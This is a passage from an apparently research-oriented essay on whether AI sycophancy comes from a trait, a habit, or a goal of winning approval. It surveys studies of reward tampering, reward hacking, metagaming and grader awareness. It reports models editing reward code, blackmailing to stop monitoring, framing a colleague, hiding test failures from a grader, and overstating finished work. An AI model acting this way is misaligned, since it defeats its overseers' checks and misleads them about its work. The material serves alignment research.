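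Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position against another copy. The defender abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger's rebuttals drew on invented personal experience than when they were generic. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since a person's experience can be a better argument than a bare objection. On factual exam questions, profiles did not systematically increase agreement with wrong answers.

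Only warmth rose in every role, whereas a single agreeable disposition should have raised agreement as well. This fits the earlier evidence that praise and agreement are separate inside models. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models imitate how people behave in each role, so that an adviser uses knowledge of a client to diagnose the problem, while a friend uses it to keep the peace. An approval goal could produce the same pattern if clients reward insight and friends reward harmony. The models also became more open to the user's position when they predicted that the user wanted validation, which supports the goal account, but a warm person would do the same. To test the goal account, researchers would have to ask each model beforehand which reply the user would rate highest, then check whether its behaviour matched the prediction even when that meant being cold.

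Both studies used posts from the same forum. Giving models a profile didn't change how much they blamed the poster, but two weeks of conversation made them find fault less often. The profiles were random and may have contained little about what would please anyone. Still, an assistant seeking approval would have had more information to use in both cases, and the conversation itself seems to have mattered more than the information.

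### A new way to obtain reward

If a model gains access to the file that stores its score, an approval goal gives it a reason to alter the score, but a trait or a reflex does not.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned to game its training would go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained the model in a series of environments that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The earliest rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one let the model alter a checklist to hide that it had left tasks undone. They then placed the model in a new environment where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in fewer than one in a hundred trials, and sometimes hid the change as well. Retraining the model not to game the early environments, including the sycophancy one, made tampering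 rarer but didn't eliminate it.

Neither warmth towards users nor a fixed phrase explains why a model would edit reward code, so something broader had carried over from the earlier environments. But a model that consistently pursued approval by any means should have tampered nearly every time it noticed the chance, so the low rate of tampering suggests a weak or occasional motive. The earlier environments also taught the model to cover up unfinished work, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering.

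In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Once the models had learned reward hacking, they also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. The researchers then tried a technique called inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked, but they largely did not develop the wider misconduct.

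Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. They then tested the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could blackmail someone to stop a system that would monitor it from being introduced. In another, it was a trading assistant that could fabricate a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the assistant's role.

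Runs in which models learned to hack without an inoculating prompt had overall misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where 1 is the worst possible. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that never hacked.

A change of character easily explains this. According to the persona selection model, training strengthens whichever characters would have given the reinforced reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unscrupulous character would exploit a broken test 90% of the time and a scrupulous one 5%. Each reinforced exploit then multiplies the odds in favour of the unscrupulous character by 18. If the prompt permits exploiting the test, both might do it 90% of the time, and the odds don't change. An unscrupulous character would also frame a colleague, although nothing in the programming tasks rewarded that.

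An approval goal explains the result less well, because permission changes neither the tests nor the scores. Both versions of the training reward the same exploits, so both should strengthen a motive to score well by any means that works. Someone could reply that a model hacking against its overseers' wishes learns to see them as opponents, while a model hacking with permission has no need to. That would explain the attempts to block monitoring, but it would less easily explain the framing of a colleague.

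Jose and Stastny's main experiment makes this reply harder to defend. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, instead of giving permission in the prompt. The model came to approve of hacking, defended it in debate and rated its own exploits more favourably. After the same reinforcement learning, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than those of the model that had not been trained on the documents. If misconduct depended on whether the model thought its overseers minded, the documents should have reduced it.

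A simple version of the character account also has trouble explaining this result, since a model that sincerely thought hacking was innocent should not have inferred a bad character from it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct, whatever opinion the model expressed. In a further test, documents linked hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that then learned to hack adopted those stances. Invented documents could apparently add a new association but not override an old one. Højmark and colleagues mostly planted new facts, such as a grader's preference about quotation marks, which are the kind that models seem to absorb.

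Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a similar explanation for models fine-tuned on examples without any reward. They told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and found less misconduct once they removed the instruction. They hypothesize that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice of the examples, so the model can fit them without becoming more malicious in general.

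The protection has limits. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that wrote insecure code under the same "evil assistant" instruction during training behaved well in standard tests, but they misbehaved when prompts resembled the training, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code. The bad character may therefore survive in a narrower set of circumstances.

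### When nobody keeps score

Without an evaluator, a model with a people-pleasing trait or reflex should behave as before, while a model whose goal is approval loses its usual reason to flatter or cheat.

nostalgebraist's essay on graded episodes, which distinguishes reflexes from flexible pursuit, also proposes that models pursue scores in contexts that look graded and behave quite differently elsewhere. A graded context, on his description, resembles a school exam, with a definite task and a result that somebody will mark. He notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. Yet he uses the model almost every day, often to discuss how to design software, and can't recall it cheating. He compares it to a graduate who would still study the marking scheme if put back in an exam hall,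 but doesn't look for one at work.

He also describes an informal comparison. When he asks a model to improve something and reports a score after each attempt, it raises the score in ways that miss the point. When he instead shows it the scoring criteria as a description of what he wants and asks it to use its judgement, the results may score slightly worse but suit him much better. He hasn't studied this systematically and presents the idea as a hypothesis.

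Ryan Greenblatt had reported a very different experience four months earlier, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. When he asked for a program to be converted to a new way of running, the model added new versions of the functions, left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach". On some kinds of very hard task, he saw cheating well over half the time. When he had other copies of the model review the work, they sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

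Some of this behaviour looks like the pursuit of approval where no formal grader exists. Greenblatt calls it apparent-success-seeking, but he suspects that a patchwork of habits and rationalisations drives most of it, rather than one coherent aim. When he asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, which supports his view. A model trying to seem successful might have kept up the pretence, unless it expected lying to have worse consequences than admitting the truth. The models also yielded much more readily to a human's hint than to an automated reviewer's criticism, which an agreeable disposition would explain.

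Greenblatt and nostalgebraist may both be describing their own use correctly. Greenblatt often leaves models to work alone for long periods on tasks that are hard to check, and he expects fewer problems when a person works closely with the model on ordinary programming. nostalgebraist mostly has conversations with models. Their uses therefore differ in length, difficulty and supervision, as well as in how much the work resembles an exam. One reader of nostalgebraist's essay thought the length of unsupervised work might matter more than whether the task looks graded.

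An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by giving a model the same tasks in four versions, with or without a visible score and with or without regular user check-ins. If nostalgebraist is right, removing the score should reduce cheating even in long unattended runs. If cheating comes from the patchwork of habits Greenblatt describes, the score should matter less than how far the task exceeds the model's abilities.

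### An open offer of reward

A more direct approach is to offer the model its supposed goal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. They then check whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept the offer, even if it understands that accepting may stop the developers from releasing it. The offer itself wouldn't appeal to a people-pleaser, though it might accept to please a researcher who seemed eager for it to. A model acting on reflex would follow its habits, probably regardless of the offer.

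Refusal is much harder to interpret, because the model has to believe the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt as soon as it reaches for the reward and train the tendency away. Let q be the probability it gives to the offer being genuine, and suppose that it gains R if the offer is genuine, nothing if it isn't, and an ordinary mark m if it declines. It accepts when

q × R > m

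With an ordinary mark of 7 out of 10 and a maximum of 10, q has to exceed 0.7. If the model can write any number into the reward and values larger numbers without limit, q only has to exceed 0.007 for a reward of 1,000. A larger offer may also be less believable, so raising R could lower q.

Developers could try to raise q by building a reputation for honesty or by training the model to trust them, but Mallen doubts that either will necessarily work. Each time they train against a model that accepted an offer, they give the next model reason to be suspicious. That model may learn that such offers are never genuine and refuse them, even though it wants reward as much as before. An influence-seeker would refuse from the start, since accepting could keep it from being released.

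Mallen therefore wants developers to look for other evidence. They can keep some high-quality checks out of training and use them only to test the finished model, which would reveal cheating that the training scores missed. They can also watch for real attempts to seize the reward signal. An early reward-seeker might make such attempts carelessly, because being caught after the episode wouldn't affect anything it cares about. But a company that keeps finding these signs has to release a model it knows is flawed, train the signs away, or fall behind its competitors.

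### Training against flattery

Suppose developers penalise every compliment the assistant gives to business plans. If the compliments came from a single people-pleasing disposition, that disposition should weaken everywhere, so the assistant should also give in less under pressure. If they came from a reflex for praising plans, only that reflex should fade. If they came from a goal of winning approval, the goal should survive, and the assistant should pursue it by doing something else the evaluator likes.

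*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives some evidence that sycophancy is linked to other behaviour. The study fine-tuned three models to be sycophantic, then sent them 296 harmful requests, each followed by a few words of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment that urged the model to comply. The refusal rate fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the next and 27.7 in the largest. Flattery and giving in to an emotional appeal are different acts, so this looks like a disposition spreading from one to the other. But fine-tuning on other material can also weaken refusals, so a comparison with a neutral dataset is important.

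Displacement, which the goal account predicts, can also happen without a goal. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with and without a penalty on long answers. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also began to express more confidence and answered open trivia questions less accurately. Neither of these last two changes occurred without the penalty.

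The formula for how training changes the probability of each reply shows how the same thing could happen with flattery. In this invented example, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(3 × score) and then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. The penalty lowers the score of gushing praise by two points.

| Reply to the woman | Share at first | Score | After training | After training with the penalty |
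|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise | 30% | 2.0 | 91% | 3% |
| Calm assurance that the plan is sound | 10% | 1.5 | 7% | 75% |
| Warning about the delivery cost | 60% | 0.5 | 2% | 22% |

A test that counted compliments would show near-complete success, yet more than three quarters of the replies would still endorse the plan. The calculation doesn't include a wish for approval. The penalty eliminated the highest-scoring reply, so training favored the next-highest. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed collection of replies can't show whether a fault has disappeared or been replaced by another. They recommend examining what the trained model itself writes and measuring several faults at once. They surveyed 30 published remedies, and none came with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened.

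Developers could also apply inoculation to flattery. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that explicitly requesting an unwanted behaviour during training made models learn it less, with little loss of the skills they were meant to learn. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing models from learning it. A developer whose raters favour praise could instruct the assistant to flatter throughout training and then remove the instruction. If the ratings would otherwise have taught the assistant an agreeable character, the instruction should make it less likely to acquire one.

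The same training might not change an assistant that already had an approval goal, and it might stop flattering only because the instruction was gone. If researchers then led it to believe that graders still reward praise, it would call the woman's plan excellent again.

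## Whether more capable models shift from habits to approval maximization

Even if today's models flatter people mostly from habit or warmth, more capable ones might do it to gain approval. The argument is that a model able to predict what its evaluator wants should score at least as well as one with fixed habits, because it can copy any habit that earns reward and drop the rest. Its advantage should grow as developers train on more kinds of task, since a habit that suits one kind may fail on another. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores higher, so if no other motive scores as well, enough training should produce a model with an approval goal.

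Each of these claims holds only under certain conditions, and recent measurements of frontier models bear on most of them.

### What predicting the evaluator is worth

Suppose that a reply the evaluator likes scores 0.9 and any other reply scores 0.5. Let s be the share of tasks for which the model has a suitable habit, and q the share on which it would predict the evaluator's preference correctly. The average scores are

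habits = 0.5 + 0.4s

prediction = 0.5 + 0.4q

so prediction scores higher only if q is greater than s. The table uses invented values.

| Training tasks | Habits | Weaker model predicting (q = 0.6) | Stronger model predicting (q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few kinds (s = 0.9) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Many kinds (s = 0.7) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The weaker model would do better relying on its habits in both rows. For the stronger model, prediction beats habits by 0.02 when there are few kinds of task and by 0.10 when the tasks are varied. Greater capability favours prediction by raising q, and more varied tasks favour it by lowering s. A longer training run doesn't necessarily favour prediction, because it also gives the model time to learn a habit for each kind of task, which raises s.

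Real models do mispredict what will be rewarded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the example of a test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly recognise that the test is about alignment and still conclude that it rewards models that always obey.

If one stock phrase pleases the grader on every task, s is 1 and a model gains nothing by predicting what the grader will reward. nostalgebraist explains the mannerisms of Claude Fable 5 this way. But a stock phrase can't satisfy a grader that checks details specific to each task. Anthropic describes an episode from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model had to add a post to a business's social media scheduling tool. Although the task didn't mention a grader, the model listed what one would probably check, such as whether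 the post contained a certain link and no hashtags, and used the list to decide what to write.

On this reasoning, people-pleasing habits should last longest in conversation, where a pleasing manner accounts for much of the score. Models should first start predicting what will score well on tasks where a program checks the result. Consistent with this, most of the evidence for such prediction comes from programming and computer-use tasks.

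### Metagaming

Training can strengthen reasoning about the evaluator only if the model sometimes tries it. Suppose a model does so on 1% of its tasks. In the idealised formula for training against a score, the odds of using an approach grow by a factor of e^(k × score advantage), where k is the strength of the optimisation. With k at 50, an advantage of 0.10 raises the share from 1% to 60%, but an advantage of 0.02 raises it only to 2.7%. Doubling k raises these shares to over 99% and about 7%. A small advantage may therefore have little effect by the time a training run ends.

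OpenAI's o3 reasoned more and more about evaluators as its training went on. Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, described this as metagaming, a term from tabletop games for acting on knowledge that a player's character couldn't have. In a model, metagaming includes more than suspecting a test. A model is also metagaming if it obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying, whether it is in training, in a test or in public use, and whether or not there is a monitor.

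The finding came from a 2025 study by Schoen and others of training against scheming. They had noticed that the released o3 sometimes produced remarks that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. To find where the remarks came from, researchers examined part of o3's capability training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during this training, although it included no alignment tasks. They stayed at zero on capability tests, but broader reasoning about graders and oversight rose on both kinds of test.

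Schoen and Nitishinskaya write on OpenAI's alignment site that o3 did not become significantly better over this period at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked. It does seem to have become more inclined to think about evaluation. They also saw more reasoning about the reward process when they gave safety-trained models further capability training, though they haven't investigated this in depth.

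Longer reasoning doesn't explain well why the model mentioned graders more often. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. A fixed verbal habit of mentioning tests doesn't explain the results well either. In one set of questions, when o3 was told that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, its reasoning about being tested increased over training. There was no such increase when o3 was told that a score below the threshold would block deployment. A verbal habit should have grown in both versions.

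Misconduct did not increase as much as metagaming did. The rate of misaligned acts in the tests was often already high and either stayed high or rose, while successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare. In one transcript the model reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which is close to Carlsmith's description of a reward-on-the-episode seeker. But written reasoning like this doesn't establish why the model misbehaved.

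Later safety training had mixed effects. In a coding task that the model couldn't complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% between the end of this capability training and release. In the questions about blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned acts rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders.

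Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Automated flagging followed by manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. The two rates come from different models, so they aren't comparable. They count only what models wrote down, so they are lower bounds on how often models consider an evaluator.

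### Grader awareness in Claude and GPT-5.6

Anthropic called speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the training of Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. The company used automated tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated purpose. For example, it sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

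To look for thoughts the model didn't write down, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a network's activations into short descriptions in plain language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic decoded 50 tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes and had a Claude-based classifier judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, it found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. In about 0.5% of episodes, the awareness looked exploitative, with the model adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the method for precise estimates, and the 5% may be too low because so few tokens were sampled.

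Opus 4.8 nevertheless behaved better than its predecessors on most measures. It was the first Claude model with a failure rate of zero in a test of whether models report flawed results uncritically. It also gave dishonest reports of its own programming work about a fifth as often as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model. A more honest character could explain this improvement, but so could an approval goal if the graders had become better at catching dishonesty. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment, and the review noted that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

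In very rare cases during internal use, Opus 4.8 tried to get around an automated grader. In one, a second language model read the latest part of each transcript and, if it saw evidence of failing tests, told Opus 4.8 to continue. Opus 4.8 found the script behind these messages and decided that the grader was wrong. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push earlier failures out of the grader's view. A habit of using stock phrases can't explain this plan, because it depended on how much text this particular grader could read. The grader was unrelated to training rewards, so the model was not trying to raise a training score. It may have been trying to end a task it believed it had completed.

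The trend continues in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it unwritten, and finds that the rate differs between groups of coding environments. According to a second-hand summary by Digital Applied (2026), hidden awareness of grading appeared in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, and was actively exploitative in 6%. These figures can't be compared with the 5% and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which come from a sample across all of its reinforcement learning. Mythos 5's shortcomings listed by Anthropic also include an attempt to pass off the model's code as a person's to avoid a second review.

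OpenAI measures metagaming by having another model read the written reasoning. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a suite of tests when both reasoned at the same effort. The rate was much higher on impossible coding tasks than on most tests, and almost zero in simulations of ordinary ChatGPT and Codex traffic. Across GPT-5.6 Sol's training data as a whole, the rate drifted slightly upward, with large differences between datasets, and on some evaluations it fell significantly. This trend is weaker than the one in o3.

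A fall in written metagaming may also become harder to interpret, because a model that can control what it writes while reasoning could avoid mentioning the grader. OpenAI tested how well models follow instructions about the form of their private reasoning. On reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

### Motives that score as well

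The weakest part of the argument for a shift is the claim that no other motive scores as well. If graders reward only good work, a model that simply wants to do good work matches the best score available. A well-meaning model falls behind only where the grader makes mistakes that another model would exploit:

shortfall = share of tasks with an exploitable grader × points lost on each

If 5% of graders are exploitable and each lowers the honest model's score by 0.4 points, the average shortfall is 0.02 points, the same small advantage that barely grew at k = 50. Developers can reduce it further by repairing their graders. The woman's meal-subscription plan is a harder case, because a rater who doesn't notice the missing delivery cost will mark the honest warning down every time.

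On some tests, cheating can raise a model's score a lot. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete rose about tenfold, to more than 270 hours, when METR counted cheating runs as successes. METR considered none of its estimates reliable. If training environments could be exploited in the same way and nobody corrected the scores, a well-meaning model would score far below one that cheated.

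Well-meaning models may think about graders too. An assistant that wanted to give the woman good advice might ask what a sensible reviewer would look for, and this would appear as metagaming in its written reasoning. Models' increasing attention to graders is therefore weaker evidence that they want graders' approval. The widening grader gap in o3 is more direct evidence because it measures whose preferences the model followed.

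Other alternatives are less reassuring, because Carlsmith's schemers and Mallen's influence-seekers would score as well as a model that wants approval for its own sake.

### Switching policy by context

A model might also pursue scores only on tasks that look graded, as nostalgebraist suggests, and keep an agreeable character elsewhere. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, an early research update from 2026, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers built a steering vector from 270 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed in whether a script or a person would evaluate the answer.

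Steering towards automated grading made the model more willing to let a person die in a fictional scenario and to leak a company's secrets. On a test of common misconceptions, it more often gave answers it knew to be false, sometimes reasoning that trivia quizzes tend to accept popular mistakes. Steering towards a human evaluator made the model warmer and, on tasks with a flawed grading instruction, led it to give better answers that scored lower. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the model was more sycophantic when steered towards a human evaluator and equally or less sycophantic when steered towards an automated one. The researchers are less confident in the sycophancy results than in their main ones.

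A model with an approval goal would behave partly like this, since warmth is rewarded by people but not by scripts. But no script rewards murder in a story, so the researchers think the vector also shifts the model's whole persona, perhaps into one that treats the task as a game to win by any means. Their earlier post, *RL creates split personas*, suggested that reinforcement learning might leave a model with a decent character in alignment tests and a ruthless one in tasks with checked answers. If so, more training might strengthen the ruthless persona in those tasks without changing how the model talks to the woman about her business.

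A reader who reran some of the experiments found that the vector combined the presence of a machine grader with a reward for exact correctness instead of overall quality. The reader steered with each part separately and measured how far the model favoured a flawed scoring instruction over the quality of its answer. For the grader part, moving from strong steering towards the human side to strong steering towards the machine side raised this measure from 8 to 30. The exact-correctness part raised it only from 11 to 16, and a random vector changed it from 17 to 14. In the murder and leaking scenarios, random steering also changed behaviour a good deal, so some of the reported shifts may be noise. The whole result comes from one small model.

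### What drove the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

This is the most serious known case of agents going far outside their task because of a scorer. The agents can't have been responding to a user's feelings, because there was no user. The attack fits the prediction that capable models will investigate their evaluators when doing so might help. But the agents may not have valued the score for its own sake, since the evaluation had given them a goal and learning how success would be judged was one way to pursue that goal. METR inferred its conclusion from the agents' conduct and reasoning in a single incident. That conclusion concerns a scoring system,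 and nothing in it suggests that the agents wanted a person to like them.

### Flattery across generations

If more capable models came to pursue people's approval, one might expect flattery to grow with each generation. Early studies found that larger models echoed users' opinions more. The newest evidence is limited, but it doesn't show a similar increase.

Anthropic's automated audits include sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas, as one of seven measures of misleading users. In each audit, another model plays users and sets up scenarios in about 2,600 sessions, and a judge scores the results. Opus 4.8 was significantly better than Opus 4.7 on most aspects of honesty, and Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 overall. The improvement in Opus 4.8 may not have included sycophancy, and people who tried the model before its release still reported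 mild sycophancy.

They also complained that it argued too much about facts, stopped to ask needless questions and told users to go to bed. Few people would rate this behaviour highly, so if the model was getting better at pursuing approval, it was not pursuing approval from these users.

The clearest contrast is that dishonesty about work fell while reasoning about graders rose. According to Digital Applied's summary, 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries in a test of coding sessions were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. The drop from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is about as large as the nearly 17-fold drop Anthropic reports.

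Some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Opus 4.8 rated most of the simulated audit sessions as less realistic than real ones. When researchers suppressed its representations of being evaluated, it left out important facts more often and disclosed its own mistakes less often, though the general quality of its replies also fell. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of evaluation may make the model modestly more honest. If a model recognises a sycophancy test, its sycophancy score could be too low for the same reason.

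An accurately measured decline in flattery wouldn't show which account is right, because training against flattery could reduce it whether it came from a trait or an approval goal. Researchers would have to measure belief sensitivity in successive models to find out.

### Capability, amount of training and kind of reward

In the period when models began to reason about graders, they also became more capable, developers used much more reinforcement learning, and a growing share of the reward came from checked outcomes instead of human raters. People who argue that models shift toward maximizing approval usually attribute this to capability, but either of the other changes could have produced the same trend.

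Opus 4.8 is evidence that capability isn't the only cause. Its reviewers saw it mention graders and hidden tests more often than they remembered earlier models doing, including Mythos Preview, which was more capable. If capability alone caused the trend, Mythos Preview should have mentioned them more often than Opus 4.8. The comparison is anecdotal because it relies on the reviewers' memory.

The amount of reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation, because several studies followed a model through its training. During a single training run, o3's metagaming and grader gap both rose while its pretraining stayed the same. Anthropic found that grader awareness also increased during the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But capability usually improves during such a run too, so these studies can't fully separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning. o3's skill at spotting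 test transcripts didn't change, but that rules out only one way capability might have mattered.

The effect of the kind of reward is harder to isolate. The capability training that increased metagaming consisted largely of tasks with checkable results, so a longer run also meant more practice at satisfying tests. The steering results from Qwen suggest that a human evaluator brings out flattery and an automated one brings out exploitation. These results come from a finished model, so they can't show which kind of training produced these associations.

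For a direct comparison, researchers could train several copies of one network with the same amount of reinforcement learning, rewarding some based on human ratings and others based on checked outcomes. Repeating this with a larger network would separately test the effect of capability. They could periodically count how often each copy reasoned about its evaluator during training, and measure its belief sensitivity with respect to both raters and automated graders. If the kind of reward matters most, the copies trained on ratings should become attentive to people and the others to tests.

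So far, nearly all the evidence for a shift concerns graders' scores. Models have guessed at hidden tests, searched for scoring code and arranged their output to suit a program that reads it. This doesn't settle whether the same models are also getting better at making people like them. The reasoning that earns a high score on a programming test might also help a model please a person rating its advice about a meal business. But that person's approval depends on her feelings and beliefs, and training on test results gives a model little practice at predicting those.
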